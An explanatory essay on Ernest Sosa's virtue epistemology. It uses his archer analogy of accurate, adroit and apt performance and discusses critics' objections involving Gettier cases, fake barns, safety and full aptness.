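# Sosa's archer: the AAA model of knowledge as apt performance

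## The archer's shot and the idea of knowledge as apt belief

Ernest Sosa (born 1940), a philosopher at Rutgers University, based his AAA model of knowledge on a comparison between believing and archery. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits its target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. He holds that a belief can have the same merits, that it is accurate if it is true, and that knowledge is apt belief. The model belongs to virtue epistemology, a family of theories that explain knowledge through the abilities or good intellectual character of the knower.

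Sosa designed the theory to answer two questions from Plato, and takes up both in *Knowing full well* (Sosa, 2008). In the *Theaetetus* Plato asks what knowledge is, and in the *Meno* he asks why it is worth more than a belief that merely happens to be true. A person who guesses right has a true belief but doesn't know, so the first question becomes what a true belief needs in addition. Competent believing is not enough, because someone can competently believe a falsehood and competently deduce from it a conclusion that happens to be true. This is one way for a Gettier case to arise, in which a justified true belief seems not to be knowledge. Plato illustrates the second question with a traveller who has a true belief about the way to Larissa and gets there just as surely as one who knows the way, which makes it hard to see why anyone should prefer to know.

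Sosa thinks a single, more basic question underlies both. When we rank knowledge above a lucky true belief, we are making an evaluation, and he asks what kind of evaluation it is. He answers that we evaluate beliefs as we evaluate tennis serves and archery shots.

The theory began in the closing pages of *The Raft and the Pyramid* (1980), where Sosa proposed that justification attaches first to intellectual virtues, stable dispositions that help people reach the truth, and only secondarily to the beliefs that come from them. He introduced the archer in his 2005 John Locke Lectures at Oxford, which became *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). The survey *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* counts the comparison of beliefs with performances as that book's central innovation.

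### Five shots and five beliefs

A performance, in Sosa's usage, is anything done or sustained with an aim, so that it can succeed or fail. A competence is a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries while in suitable condition and surroundings. A performance is *accurate* if it reaches its aim. It is *adroit* if it comes from exercising a competence, whether or not it succeeds. It is *apt* if it is accurate because adroit, that is, if the success itself manifests the performer's competence. To manifest a disposition is to show it in an outcome, as a glass shows its fragility when it breaks on the floor.

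Since an apt performance must also be accurate and adroit, only five combinations are possible. The beliefs in the table all concern whether it is noon, and the stopped clock example comes from Bertrand Russell.

| Shot | Matching belief | Accurate | Adroit | Apt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice shoots wildly and misses | A man in a windowless room believes on a hunch that it is noon; it is three o'clock | No | No | No |
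| An expert shoots well, but a gust carries the arrow wide | A woman reads a clock that has always kept good time and believes that it is noon; the clock stopped at midnight, and it is three o'clock | No | Yes | No |
| A novice shoots wildly and hits | The man has his hunch, and it is noon | Yes | No | No |
| An expert shoots well, one gust carries the arrow off course, and a second brings it back | The woman reads the stopped clock, and by chance she does so at noon | Yes | Yes | No |
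| An expert shoots well in still air and hits | The woman reads the clock at noon, and it is running | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two-gust shot matters most to the theory. The expert releases the arrow with an angle, direction and speed that would take it to the bull's-eye in normal conditions. For Sosa, the shot manifests skill in this way, so it is adroit whatever happens afterwards. The first gust then pushes the arrow so far aside that it would miss the target altogether, but the second happens to push it back by the right amount. The arrow strikes the bull's-eye, so the shot is accurate. However, the hit does not manifest the archer's skill, because the first gust had put the arrow on course to miss, and only the second gust corrected it.

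The archer's skill is among the causes of the hit, since without that release the arrow would not have been where the second gust could move it. Aptness requires more than this, but how much more is not obvious. Pritchard (2009), in *Apt performance and epistemic value*, observes that Sosa does not say how to understand "because". The natural reading is that the skill must be the best explanation of the success, but Pritchard reports that Sosa's view is quite different and appeals to the idea of a power. The two-gust shot is not apt on either reading, so the example cannot settle which is right.

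The woman who looks at the stopped clock at noon is in the archer's position. She reads the dial correctly and has good reason to trust the clock, but her belief is true because she happened to look at the right time. In answer to the *Theaetetus*, Sosa holds that for a belief to be knowledge, its truth has to come through the believer's competence. He calls apt belief "animal knowledge", the basic grade, and adds higher grades for people who also judge their own chances of success well.

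### Seat, shape and situation

Sosa explains competence with the example of a driver, which J. Adam Carter sets out in a review of Sosa's textbook *Epistemology* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A good driver who is asleep or drunk has not forgotten how to drive. The skill still has its *seat* in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, and Sosa calls this the innermost competence. The inner competence also requires the right *shape*, which for a driver means being awake, sober and alert. The complete competence requires both of these and the right *situation*, such as a sound road surface and enough light. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* finds an early version of the scheme in a 1981 paper, where Sosa tied the reliability of an intellectual virtue to the subject's "normal state and surroundings".

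Sosa lists the absence of wind among the conditions appropriate to an archer's shot, along with enough light and a distance within proper bounds. An archer in a gusty wind therefore has the seat and shape but lacks the situation. When Sosa grades the two-gust shot as adroit, he can only be referring to the archer's inner competence. Similarly, the woman with the stopped clock has eyes and a mind that work properly, but she lacks a working clock.

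According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sosa holds that somebody has to select beforehand which shapes and situations count toward a competence, that the selection differs from one domain to another, and that it reflects what a community cares about. One could define a driving ability for any conditions at all, including driving underwater after a gallon of wine, but nobody prizes underwater driving, so failure at it does not count against a driver. For the same reason, we judge eyesight by how well a sober person sees in good light. The selection can also exclude conditions in which people perform very well. Sosa denies that the cyclist Lance Armstrong's disposition to win remained a competence once drugs had produced his shape. Carter doubts that the fact of enhancement alone can settle such cases, and thinks that it may matter how a person uses the enhancement.

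Carter also sees a tension here. If knowledge consists in the exercise of competences, and a community's interests help determine which dispositions count as competences, then whether someone knows depends partly on what other people value. Yet Sosa elsewhere sets some conditions aside because they are no concern of a knower as such, and one would expect a community's values to be among them. Knowledge does depend on those values, though perhaps less than it sounds, since a community may decide that a test of eyesight presupposes daylight but not whether a particular person's eyes are accurate in daylight.

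### Why knowing is better than being right by luck

The *Meno* question is harder to answer if we grant that belief aims at truth. Someone who asks a question wants the correct answer, and a lucky true belief seems to give them all they want. Sosa replies that knowledge is better than lucky true belief because any performance that succeeds through competence is better, as a performance, than one that succeeds through luck. A clumsy amateur's lucky ace, for example, is a lesser shot than a champion's, even if it matches the champion's in pace and placement.

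Sosa chooses examples to show that how good a shot is "as a performance" does not depend on the value of its result. A man draws a large circle in the sand by his feet, aims his gun and hits it. The target is silly, and nobody generally wants more hits of this kind, but the shot is accurate, and if he steps back far enough it may be excellent. A murderer's shot can be excellent too. Someone else shoots at an attacker's head in self-defence, misses, and hits the shoulder, which stops the attack. That shot is bad as a performance but worth far more than the shot at the circle.

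Beliefs follow the same pattern. Someone could scoop up some sand, count the grains and come to know how many there are. Satisfying this curiosity has a little value, but Sosa thinks the clutter and wasted attention may leave the person worse off overall. Still, as an answer to the question, knowing the number is better than getting it right by luck. Sosa therefore claims only that it is always better in *some* respect to know. Carter's *Stratified Virtue Epistemology* (2023) defends a similar view, that an achievement is better than a mere success, although its triviality or wickedness can outweigh the difference.

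In a second argument, Sosa suggests that anyone who performs with an aim also aims to bring the success about. Belief would then aim at aptness as well as truth, and an apt belief would achieve both aims, while a lucky one would achieve only truth. He does not need this argument, because he holds that apt performances are better than lucky ones even if performances have no such extra aims.

This account gives Sosa an advantage over reliabilism, the view that knowledge is true belief from a reliable source. Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003), illustrates the problem for reliabilists with an espresso machine. A reliable machine is good because espresso is good, but a tasty cup tastes no better for having been made by a reliable one. Likewise, if a source of beliefs is good only because it tends to yield true ones, it adds no value to a belief that is already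 true. According to a review of *A Virtue Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sosa avoids this problem by treating beliefs like shots. A shot is the exercise of a competence, so its quality as a shot depends partly on the competence the archer exercises in it, whereas coffee is the output of a process and its quality does not depend on how the process went.

Zagzebski insists that credit can explain the value of knowledge only if a belief is related to the believer as an act, such as a shot, is related to its agent. Coffee is no better for coming from a machine that is valuable in its own right, or from one that deserves credit for it, and she complains that Sosa himself had repeatedly written of beliefs as if they were a machine's products. Pritchard points out that origins do sometimes add value, since the first book off the first printing press is worth more than an exact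 replica purely because of how it was made. He agrees that apt successes have value of this kind, though he denies that knowledge is the same thing as apt belief. But the book shows only that origins can add value, and Sosa still needs the comparison with performances to show that they do so for beliefs.

### Is a belief a performance?

Matthew Chrisman argues that belief is not a performance. A shot involves change and is directed at an end, whereas a belief is a state, a way a person is, and on his view states are not directed at anything. He grants that beliefs have a standard of correctness, namely truth, but a completed crossword also has one, since it is correct if it matches the solution. The performance is the act of filling in the squares, which someone can do well or badly, and not the ink left on the page.

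Sosa's defence is that he uses the word "performance" broadly. Joshua Schechter reports in *Aiming at Aptness* that Sosa's performances include states as well as actions and processes, so long as they have a built-in aim, which may come from a function rather than an intention. Sosa's own examples include a heart that helps the blood to circulate, a thermostat that turns on a furnace and a bridge that withstands a storm. Chrisman could concede the heart and the thermostat, since both of them do something. The bridge is a better test because its performance consists in staying where it is. Sosa says we credit the bridge if its good performance flows from its state and constitution. The three tests seem to fit this case too. A bridge might stand through the storm because it is sound, or because a fallen tree happened to wedge under a failing pier, and only in the first case would its standing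 be apt. So the absence of change does not disqualify a belief from being a performance.

The crossword example is harder to dismiss, because ink can be correct without having a function. Whether a belief is more like the bridge or the ink depends on whether beliefs have a function, and Sosa holds that they do. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he said that perceptual systems and the beliefs that guide ordinary behaviour aim at accuracy in this functional sense, without anyone intending it. He went further about beliefs that people form by conscious judgment, calling them a kind of action spread over time, like that of human statues who stay motionless at tourist sites.

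One could instead say that the performance is the *forming* of a belief rather than the belief itself. Chrisman replies that he believes his parents were born in Eastern Kentucky but has no idea how he came to believe it or whether he did so skilfully. What matters is whether he should hold the belief now, given everything else he has learned. The human statue suits this example much better than the archer does, since one can hold still well or badly at every moment. Chrisman accepts that people maintain their beliefs well or badly, but he compares this to maintaining a marriage, which has no end point, and concludes that aptness does not apply to it. That inference is doubtful, because a statue's performance has no built-in finish either, and yet the performer succeeds or fails at keeping still from one minute to the next. Chrisman's example does show that we can learn little about old beliefs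 from the archer, whose skill is all in the release.

### Is truth a good aim?

The murderer's shot helped Sosa separate the quality of a shot from the value of its result, but it raises a problem for him if beliefs are performances. Schechter points out that calling a performance accurate, adroit or apt takes its aim for granted. A performance can be apt even if its aim is abhorrent, like an assassin's, or pointless, like making the third-largest ball of twine in the area. Representing the world correctly, by contrast, seems to be a good aim, as a matter of rationality rather than morals or self-interest. Accuracy, adroitness and aptness don't explain why this aim differs from the other two.

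Schechter considers several answers on Sosa's behalf. A believer will prefer the belief to succeed rather than fail, and other people will judge it partly by whether it reaches its aim. Truth is the standard that governs this domain, and we all share the aim of getting things right. But all of these points would also hold for assassination in a community of assassins with a common aim and common standards. They may explain why truth looks good to people who already seek it, but they do not show that truth is a better aim than a stranger's death.

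Sosa could also leave the problem to what he calls intellectual ethics, a separate inquiry into which questions deserve attention. Schechter objects to this. On his reading, Sosa makes the worth of an aim depend on the particular agent's attitudes, so intellectual ethics would give no grounds for criticizing a person who cared neither for truth nor for anything that truth would serve. Schechter also thinks that being better than ignorance is part of what knowledge is, so a theory of knowledge ought to explain this without relying on a separate inquiry. He imagines a man who spends his life on a sofa watching colours play across a screen while an apparatus keeps him fed and healthy. The man never tries to predict or explain anything. Schechter thinks such a man fails by the standards of reason, whatever his goals are.

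Readers who do not share that reaction to the man on the sofa will find the objection less troubling. Even if they do share it, Sosa's answer to the *Meno* is unaffected, because Plato compares two people who both have the right answer, and aptness still distinguishes the one who knows from the one who was lucky. But Sosa cannot explain in the same way why either of them is better off than someone who is wrong or who never asked. Schechter presents this as a gap that Sosa could fill. He thinks the best way to fill it is to say that reason requires everyone to have certain aims. He also thinks that performance is no longer fundamental to a theory that includes such requirements.

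## Gettier cases: the colleague who does not own a Ford

Many philosophers once took knowledge to be justified true belief. Edmund Gettier (1963) published a three-page paper with two cases in which somebody has a justified true belief but lacks knowledge. In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. Gettier denies that Smith knows his conclusion, because the coins in Smith's own pocket make it true and he has counted only the ones in Jones's.

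In Sosa's terms, Smith competently believes a falsehood and competently deduces a truth from it. His conclusion is true and competently reached, but it is not knowledge, so Sosa needs aptness as a further condition.

### Nogot and Havit

Sosa tests his account on a case that Keith Lehrer published in 1965 and John Turri retells in *Manifest Failure* (2011). Sarah sees her trusted colleague Mr Nogot arrive at work in a new Ford. He tells her how delighted he is with it, and she has no reason to doubt him, so she believes the car is his. She concludes that someone in her office owns a Ford. But Nogot, acting out of character, is playing a practical joke on her and doesn't own a Ford. Sarah doesn't know that Mr Havit, a clerk on his first day, does own one.

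Sarah's belief that someone in her office owns a Ford is accurate because Havit owns one. It is also adroit, since she used her eyes, relied on someone who had earned her trust and reasoned correctly. But she is right only because the office has just hired Havit, so the belief is not apt. Nogot's joke corresponds to the first gust in the two-gust shot, and Havit's car corresponds to the second.

The comparison is a little loose, because the gusts come after the archer shoots, while Nogot's joke is under way before Sarah forms her belief. It would be closer if the archer shot at a decoy and the arrow went through it into a real target behind. *Unreflective Epistemology* (Kelp 2014) retells a similar case invented by Roderick Chisholm. A reliable sheep-spotter sees a dog dressed up as a sheep and believes that there is a sheep ahead, and there is one, hidden behind the dog. The sheep-spotter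 doesn't deduce anything from a false belief, so the trouble can't lie in deduction as such.

A simpler diagnosis, along the lines of one Gilbert Harman proposed, would be that Sarah relies on a falsehood and that nobody can gain knowledge that way. Turri objects with the case of Hans, who brings 100 copies of a handout to a talk, counts 53 people and infers that he has enough. There are only 52, because someone changed seats and Hans counted him twice. Hans surely knows he has enough, even though he inferred it from a false belief. Aptness can explain the difference between him and Sarah. Her observation of Nogot doesn't account for her being right, but his counting does account for his being right, since an error of one hardly matters when he has nearly fifty copies to spare.

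All this assumes that Sarah doesn't know. A few philosophers think that people in Gettier cases do know, and some experimenters have found that laypeople tend to agree with them. In a separate paper, Turri argues that when experimenters probe their views effectively, laypeople and non-Westerners agree with most philosophers that people in these cases don't know.

### Why she believes it and why she is right

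In *A Virtue Epistemology* Sosa grants that Sarah's competence helps to explain why her belief exists. If she had been less observant, she might have formed no belief about Fords at all. But he denies that it follows that her competence helps to explain, even "in the slightest", why the belief is correct. In Turri's parallels, a carpenter's skill may explain why a house exists but not why its owners abandoned it, and an efficient printing press may explain why a book exists but not why someone stole it.

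When we ask why Sarah's belief is correct, we are asking why it agrees with the fact, not why the fact obtains. Even if Nogot did own a Ford, Sarah's eyesight would not explain why he owned it, so if knowledge required that kind of explanation, hardly anyone would know anything. In the ordinary case, her belief agrees with the fact because she is good at finding out what her colleagues own, whereas in Lehrer's case it agrees because of a coincidence in hiring.

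Sosa can also describe Sarah's failure in terms of seat, shape and situation. According to Kelp, Sosa holds that success is apt only if it manifests a *complete* competence, which includes being in the right situation. In *Replies to My Critics*, Sosa (2010) lists truthful testimony among the conditions people need to reach the truth by trusting credible testimony. Sarah's mind and senses were working well, but her informant was lying, so her situation was no better than that of the woman with the stopped clock.

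### What "because" has to mean

The verdict on Sarah's case depends on what it takes for a belief to be true *because* it is competent. John Greco, another virtue epistemologist, offered an answer in 2003 based on how people ordinarily explain things. When we explain a fire, we usually mention the spark and leave out the oxygen, because the spark stands out. On Greco's account, for Sarah to get credit for her true belief, her abilities must be an important and necessary part of what caused it, and nothing else may "trump" them in salience. Elsewhere in the same paper he suggests that they must be the *most* salient part. Nogot's trick and Havit's car are so abnormal that they stand out more than her good eyesight, so she gets no credit for being right.

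Turri reports that many philosophers find it hard to deny that people like Sarah believe the truth because of their abilities. If Greco insists that ability must be the most salient part of the explanation, he may also have to deny that we know much of what other people tell us, since our believing the truth often owes more to the informant's ability than to our own. Salience also depends on what is unusual, and knowledge doesn't seem to depend on that in the same way. If people in Sarah's office played this joke every week, it would no longer be remarkable, but she would be no closer to knowing.

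Sosa's distinction between why a belief exists and why it is correct doesn't settle the meaning of "because" either. Turri shows this with a story about Sherlock Holmes. Holmes has worked out that Dr Hubble, who has no limp, poisoned Miss Woodbury. The crime scene would lead a competent but not masterful investigator to conclude that the murderer has a limp, and Holmes sees that Watson is about to conclude this. Holmes doesn't want Watson to be discouraged and, precisely because Watson is working so competently, decides to make his conclusion true. He kicks Hubble hard enough to give him a permanent limp. Watson then announces that the murderer has a limp.

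Watson is correct, and his competence helps explain why. If he had bungled the inspection, Holmes would have had no reason to kick anyone. Yet Watson doesn't know that the murderer has a limp. Philosophers call a causal route like this a *deviant causal chain*, in which the right sort of cause produces the right sort of effect, but in the wrong way.

According to Turri, Watson lacks a success that *manifests* his competence, as a glass manifests its fragility when it falls and breaks. Suppose instead that a guest sees a glass carafe falling and catches it because he knows glass is fragile. The carafe stays whole because it is fragile, but staying whole doesn't manifest its fragility.

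A disposition can lead to its usual outcome without manifesting itself. Turri imagines someone heating a cup of water in a microwave oven. The microwaves set fire to a badly insulated wire, the fire disables the part that generates them, and the flames spread to the cup and boil the water. The oven's power to boil water set off these events, but the oven didn't boil the water in the normal sense, and the boiling doesn't manifest that power. Similarly, if a vandal picks out a glass because it is fragile and blows it up with enough dynamite to destroy an iron pan, the glass breaks because it is fragile, but its breaking hardly manifests its fragility.

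Turri calls a performance "adept" if its success manifests the performer's competence, and identifies knowledge with adept belief. He uses "apt" only for success *because of* competence, and Watson's belief is apt in this sense. Turri's disagreement with Sosa is mostly about wording. In 2007 Sosa mentioned success that "manifests competence" as a promising alternative but didn't pursue it. He soon made it his official view, and *Replies to comments on Judgment and Agency* (Sosa 2017) still defines aptness this way.

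### Does "manifests" explain anything?

Linda Zagzebski had already proposed that people in Gettier cases reach the truth, but not "because of" their intellectual virtues. Critics called this "because of" relation obscure and uninformative, and she admitted that she had no account of it. Turri thinks that manifestation provides the missing account, but he treats manifestation as primitive, so he doesn't define it and relies on our everyday grasp of it. The worry is that he has only named the missing condition. If we can tell whether a success manifests competence only by first deciding whether the person knows, we learn nothing about knowledge from being told that it requires manifestation.

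Glasses and ovens help with this worry, since we can judge whether they manifest their dispositions without thinking about knowledge. Turri also distinguishes two ways manifestation can fail. Either the outcome is not typical of the disposition, as when the carafe stays whole, or something intervenes in producing a typical outcome, as the fire does. He puts Gettier cases in the second group. But to recognize an intervention, we already have to know how the disposition normally works. The faulty wire is as much a part of the oven as the part that generates microwaves, and we count its effect as an intervention because we know how ovens are meant to heat water. We understand much less about how a detective's judgment is meant to reach the truth, so disputed cases will remain unsettled.

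Sosa replies in *Judgment and Agency* (2015) that philosophers need the same relation to explain action and perception. Donald Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and realizes that he could let go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause what he wanted, but he doesn't drop the man intentionally. The same problem arises for perception. If a scientist sees a clock on a shelf and stimulates a blindfolded patient's brain to produce an experience of a clock just like it, the clock helps cause the experience, but the patient doesn't see it. Hazlett (2015) summarizes Sosa's proposal in *The Normativity of Mind-World Relations* as the view that action, perception and knowledge are all successes that competence causes "in the right way". For Sosa, this means in each case that the success manifests the competence.

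This is a good answer to the charge that Sosa invented the relation to deal with Gettier. It also means that he explains knowledge through something more general, which is valuable even without a definition. It helps less with hard cases, because hearing that there are similar puzzles about climbers and clocks won't help someone decide whether a particular success manifests competence.

Hetherington (2012) objects to Turri on other grounds. Gettier set his problem for fallibilists, who hold that a belief can have the justification that knowledge requires and still be false. Hetherington argues that Turri, by requiring manifestation, in effect adopts an infallibilist conception of knowledge and so answers a different question. He is partly right, because the truth of a belief can't manifest competence unless the belief is true. But the competence itself remains fallible, just as an expert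 archer still misses sometimes. Zagzebski had argued that one can always construct Gettier cases if there is a gap between truth and the other components of knowledge. If she is right, any successful answer to Gettier has to close that gap, so it seems unfair to hold this against Turri or Sosa in particular.

### Tom Grabit's mother

Jonathan Kvanvig (2010), in *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology*, argues that even an apt belief may not be knowledge. He uses a case that Lehrer and Thomas Paxson published in 1969. You see your best friend, Tom Grabit, run out of the library with a book while a security guard chases him, shouting at him to stop. You believe, correctly, that Tom is stealing the book. When the police go to Tom's home, his mother tells them that he is on holiday in Hawaii and that the thief must have been his twin brother, Buck. She is lying, and you never hear what she said. Kvanvig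 holds that her testimony prevents you from knowing that Tom stole the book, unless we add details to the case.

He thinks you do know if the details are different. In Lehrer and Paxson's version, the mother is a pathological liar, there is no twin, and the police know both facts. Kvanvig adds a version in which she is rehearsing a line from a play and the police know it. He imagines a range of cases between these and an elaborate, convincing lie. In every case you see the same thing with the same eyes in the same good light. If your belief is apt in one case, it is apt in all of them, but you have knowledge in only some. Kvanvig concludes that knowledge depends partly on what other people say and do elsewhere, and that no account of the believer's competence can capture this.

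Sosa replies that you do have animal knowledge in the Grabit case, because you saw Tom do it and your competence accounts for your being right. He had denied even animal knowledge to Sarah, whose true belief isn't explained by her competence. But he says you lack reflective knowledge, because you don't aptly take your belief to be apt. In judging whether you know, you trust by default that nothing is amiss, and you could easily have heard the mother's lie and failed to spot it. He adds that our sense that you don't know grows stronger the more easily you might have come across the lie.

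This accounts for at least some of Kvanvig's range. If the police know that the mother was rehearsing, probably nobody will pass her words on to you as news. A better test would be a convincing lie that goes straight into a sealed file you would never see. If distant events can destroy knowledge, as Kvanvig thinks, it is hard to see why sealing the file should matter. It does seem to matter, which favours Sosa.

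But Kvanvig had anticipated the move to reflective knowledge. He finds it implausible that the mother's words could leave your knowledge intact and still threaten your ability to know that you know, since the lie would have shaken your belief about Tom just as much as your belief that you knew. Sosa answers that the two beliefs rely on different competences. Your competence to recognize a theft worked in the good conditions you were actually in, whereas you would have kept your default trust even if the conditions had been bad.

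He supports this answer by comparing you with someone who sees a real barn among fakes. At the time, he thought that this person, like you, had animal but not reflective knowledge. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* reports that by 2021 he credited that person with reflective knowledge too, and said the same of other beliefs that are unsafe because the conditions for competence are fragile. If the Grabit case is one of these, Sosa can no longer explain our reluctance to say that you know by denying you reflective knowledge.

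## Fake barns and the hunter who chooses her shots

Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, naming the things they pass. He points at a barn and correctly says that it is a barn. He sees it clearly and is good at recognizing barns. But the locals have recently replaced every other barn in the area with a papier-mâché façade that looks real from the road. Alvin Goldman published this case in 1976 and credited the idea to Carl Ginet. Many philosophers deny that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, because he could so easily have been looking at a façade.

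Henry's luck differs from Sarah's. The barn he sees makes his belief true, and he recognizes it because he is good at recognizing barns, whereas Nogot's joke meant that Sarah's skill didn't explain why her belief was true. Philosophers call Henry's kind of luck *environmental* because it lies in his surroundings.

In *Hoops and Barns*, Kelp, Boult and colleagues (2017) borrow an example from Pritchard that parallels Henry's case. Someone at a shooting range has sabotaged every target but one, so that shots at the others can't hit. You happen to aim at the intact target and hit it. No gust interferes, so the hit manifests your skill and the shot seems apt. Henry's belief should be apt too, and if knowledge is apt belief, he knows.

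In 2007 Sosa accepted that conclusion. Kvanvig notes that Sosa tried to explain away our sense that Henry doesn't know, rather than adjust his theory to exclude Henry. Sosa granted Henry animal knowledge but denied him reflective knowledge, which requires an apt belief that one's belief is apt. The formula is K+(p) ↔ K(K(p)), where K is animal knowledge and K+ is reflective knowledge. Henry would have trusted his eyes just as readily in front of a façade, so when he takes his belief to be apt, he is right only by luck.

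### Safety and dreams

Henry's belief is not *safe*, meaning that it could easily have been false, given how he formed it. *Safety and dream scepticism in Sosa's epistemology* (Carter and Cowan, 2024) uses Pritchard's more exact definition. A belief is safe if and only if it remains true in most nearby possible worlds, and in all the very close ones, where the person forms it in the same way. A possible world is a way things could have been, and it is nearby if little would have to change to bring it about. Henry's belief is unsafe because he would have been wrong if he had looked at the next field instead. When you recognize your sister, your belief is safe because a world where an identical impostor has replaced her is very remote.

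Many philosophers make safety a condition of knowledge, and Sosa himself had defended such a condition in 1999. By 2007 he rejected it, partly because of an argument about dreams:

1. Suppose that knowledge requires safety. A woman who sees a computer on her desk then knows it is there only if she couldn't easily have been wrong when forming that belief in that way.
2. People who are dreaming form false beliefs on the basis of experience, just as people who are awake form true ones.
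3. Falling asleep is easy, so she could easily have been dreaming and falsely believing that there was a computer in front of her.
4. Therefore she doesn't know that there is a computer in front of her.

She surely does know, so Sosa gives up the safety condition. He doesn't accept the second step himself, because he thinks dreamers only imagine believing things, just as they only imagine climbing mountains. But that theory of dreams is controversial, and he wants an account of knowledge that doesn't depend on it.

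Carter and Cowan defend the argument against people who would rather keep safety. They cite lucid dreamers, who realize that they are dreaming, as evidence that dreamers can have beliefs. One dreamer reported working it out from a shadow that was too short for the autumn sun. They concede that a professor full of caffeine and adrenaline before an inaugural lecture is nowhere near falling asleep, but an exhausted father of two small children may be near it for much of the day. They also don't think it helps to say that dreamers form beliefs in a different way. They imagine a man who sees a real barn but has a brain lesion that would make him hallucinate one if he looked at any other barn-like structure. If hallucinating counts as a different way of forming beliefs, his belief is safe, yet anyone who denies that Henry knows will want to deny that this man knows too.

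The professor example limits the argument, because it suggests that a safety condition would rule out some of our everyday knowledge rather than nearly all of it. Even if knowledge doesn't require safety in general, it doesn't follow that Henry knows. Carter and Cowan favour a weaker condition, on which a belief must be safe only relative to the right seat, shape and situation. Dreams then don't matter, since a sleeper is in the wrong shape to identify computers. Whether façades matter depends on whether an area full of them is a suitable place for recognizing barns. Sosa has to say that it is suitable as long as Henry is looking at a real barn.

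### Diana and the shots she doesn't take

If Henry's belief is apt, what he lacks must be at the second level, and Sosa needs to explain why that level matters. In *Knowing full well*, Sosa does this by making his archer a huntress, Diana. A competitor has to shoot when her turn comes, but Diana can let an animal go if the light is poor or the range too long, so we can judge her choice of shots as well as her shooting.

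Her shot can also be *meta-apt*, which means that she takes an appropriate risk and does so through her competence at choosing targets and shots. Suppose a hunter who has been drinking recklessly shoots in stormy weather. He is still just sober enough to shoot competently, and the wind happens to drop as he releases the arrow, so his shot is apt but not meta-apt. Another hunter judges the conditions well, takes a shot well worth taking, and misses. That shot is meta-apt but not apt. A shot is *fully apt* if it is apt because it is meta-apt. Sosa says that someone who believes with full aptness "knows full well".

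Sosa also uses Diana to address a problem about suspending judgment. We say that someone with too little evidence ought to suspend judgment, and this seems to be the same kind of evaluation as saying that knowledge is better than a lucky guess. But a person who suspends judgment makes no attempt at the truth, so there seems to be nothing to call accurate or apt. Sosa compares this person to Diana when she chooses not to shoot. She still aims to avoid failing, even though she isn't trying to hit anything.

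This aim is too easy to achieve. A hunter who timidly passes up a perfect shot also avoids missing, and Sosa accepts that this forbearance is apt in a narrow sense. But he criticizes it at the second level as a poor response to the risk. Similarly, someone who suspends judgment despite overwhelming evidence avoids error but handles the risk of error badly.

By 2021, according to Greco's review of *Epistemic Explanations*, Sosa had come to hold that judging and suspending share a single aim, which is to affirm something if and only if one would do so aptly. The overcautious thinker fails at this aim because she doesn't affirm when she would have done so aptly, so Sosa no longer has to call her forbearance a success even in a narrow sense.

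### Judging and guessing

In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Sosa defines a fully apt performance as one that succeeds aptly under the guidance of the performer's apt assessment of the risk. Reflective knowledge, as he defined it in 2007, did not require this guidance. Suppose an archer aptly judges that her shot would be apt, but tosses a coin to decide whether to take it. It lands heads, so she shoots and hits. Her shot and her judgment are both apt, but the shot isn't fully apt because her judgment didn't guide it.

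Sosa also distinguishes judging from guessing. A guesser aims only to get the answer right, while someone who judges aims to get it right *aptly*. A quiz contestant who doesn't know the answer is willing to guess, but an oncologist making a diagnosis wants to reach the right one through expertise. Sosa's main example is an eye test. As the letters shrink, he loses confidence but keeps answering because the technician wants him to. Unknown to him, he is right about a certain line every year. He is guessing, without any assurance that his answers would be apt, but his eyes are reliable enough to make them apt, so he has a low grade of animal knowledge.

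Carter, in *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing*, doubts that these guesses are knowledge of any grade. He compares two of Sosa's other performers. A basketball player shoots from just inside his reliable range with no idea where that range ends. Diana, after drinking a lot of wine, shoots at a rabbit in twilight fog and thinks she has little chance of hitting it, though she is still good enough. Diana's low opinion of her chances counts against her, while the player has no opinion of his reliability. Carter argues that even reliable guessing creates doubts that prevent the guesser from knowing. If he is right, animal knowledge depends partly on people's opinions of their own competence, though it is supposed to depend only on first-level competence.

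Greco's worry is about judgment. On Sosa's earlier view, animal and reflective knowledge both aimed at truth, and reflective knowledge added a perspective on how one was achieving it. Greco doubts that ordinary human knowledge typically involves the further aim of being right aptly, and asks when and how people come to have that aim. Someone who looks out of the window to see whether it is raining seems to care only about the weather. Sosa can reply that she would not be content with a guess, and he allows assessments of risk to be implicit. But wanting a reliable answer because it is likely to be true is different from also wanting it to be apt.

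### The tomato thrower

The 2015 definition gives Sosa a second way to explain what Henry lacks. A performance is fully apt only if the performer is aptly aware that it *would* be apt. Kelp and colleagues point out that such awareness is possible only if the performance is safe from being inapt. Henry could easily have formed an inapt belief about a façade, so he doesn't know full well. This failure matters more than his lack of reflective knowledge did in 2007, because in places Sosa writes as if human knowledge generally requires knowing full well.

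Kelp and colleagues test the definition with three basketball players. Two of them, A and B, score from just inside their reliable range. A is aptly aware that he is in range and shoots because of it, but B has no clear idea how far his range extends and could just as easily have shot from too far away. Only A's shot is fully apt, which seems right, since a coach could fairly criticize B for not knowing his range.

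Player C does exactly what A does, but a fan throws a tomato that would have made him miss if a man in the next row hadn't happened to stand up and take the hit. C's shot was not safe, so by Sosa's definition it isn't fully apt, but no coach would blame C for failing to look out for tomatoes. If A and C shared a prize for the best shot of the game, it would be absurd for A to complain that C's shot was inferior. Sosa holds that full aptness is the best status a performance can have, and C's shot seems to have that status if A's does, so the definition looks too strong.

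Kelp and colleagues propose weakening it so that performers need only be safe from risks worth watching for. They think a type of risk is worth watching for if doing so improves the balance between how reliable performers are and how much they get done, and the improvement is worth the trouble. Basketball players should learn their range, which is useful and fairly easy. But a player who turned round before every shot to check for tomatoes would waste time and seem paranoid.

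The same would be true of a driver who walked round every barn to check that it had a back. Façades are then also a negligible type of risk, so Henry's belief is fully apt and he has human knowledge. Sosa can either keep the strong definition and wrongly mark down C, or adopt the weak one and lose his explanation of what Henry lacks. Earlier critics, including Jennifer Lackey, had posed a similar dilemma about knowledge from testimony.

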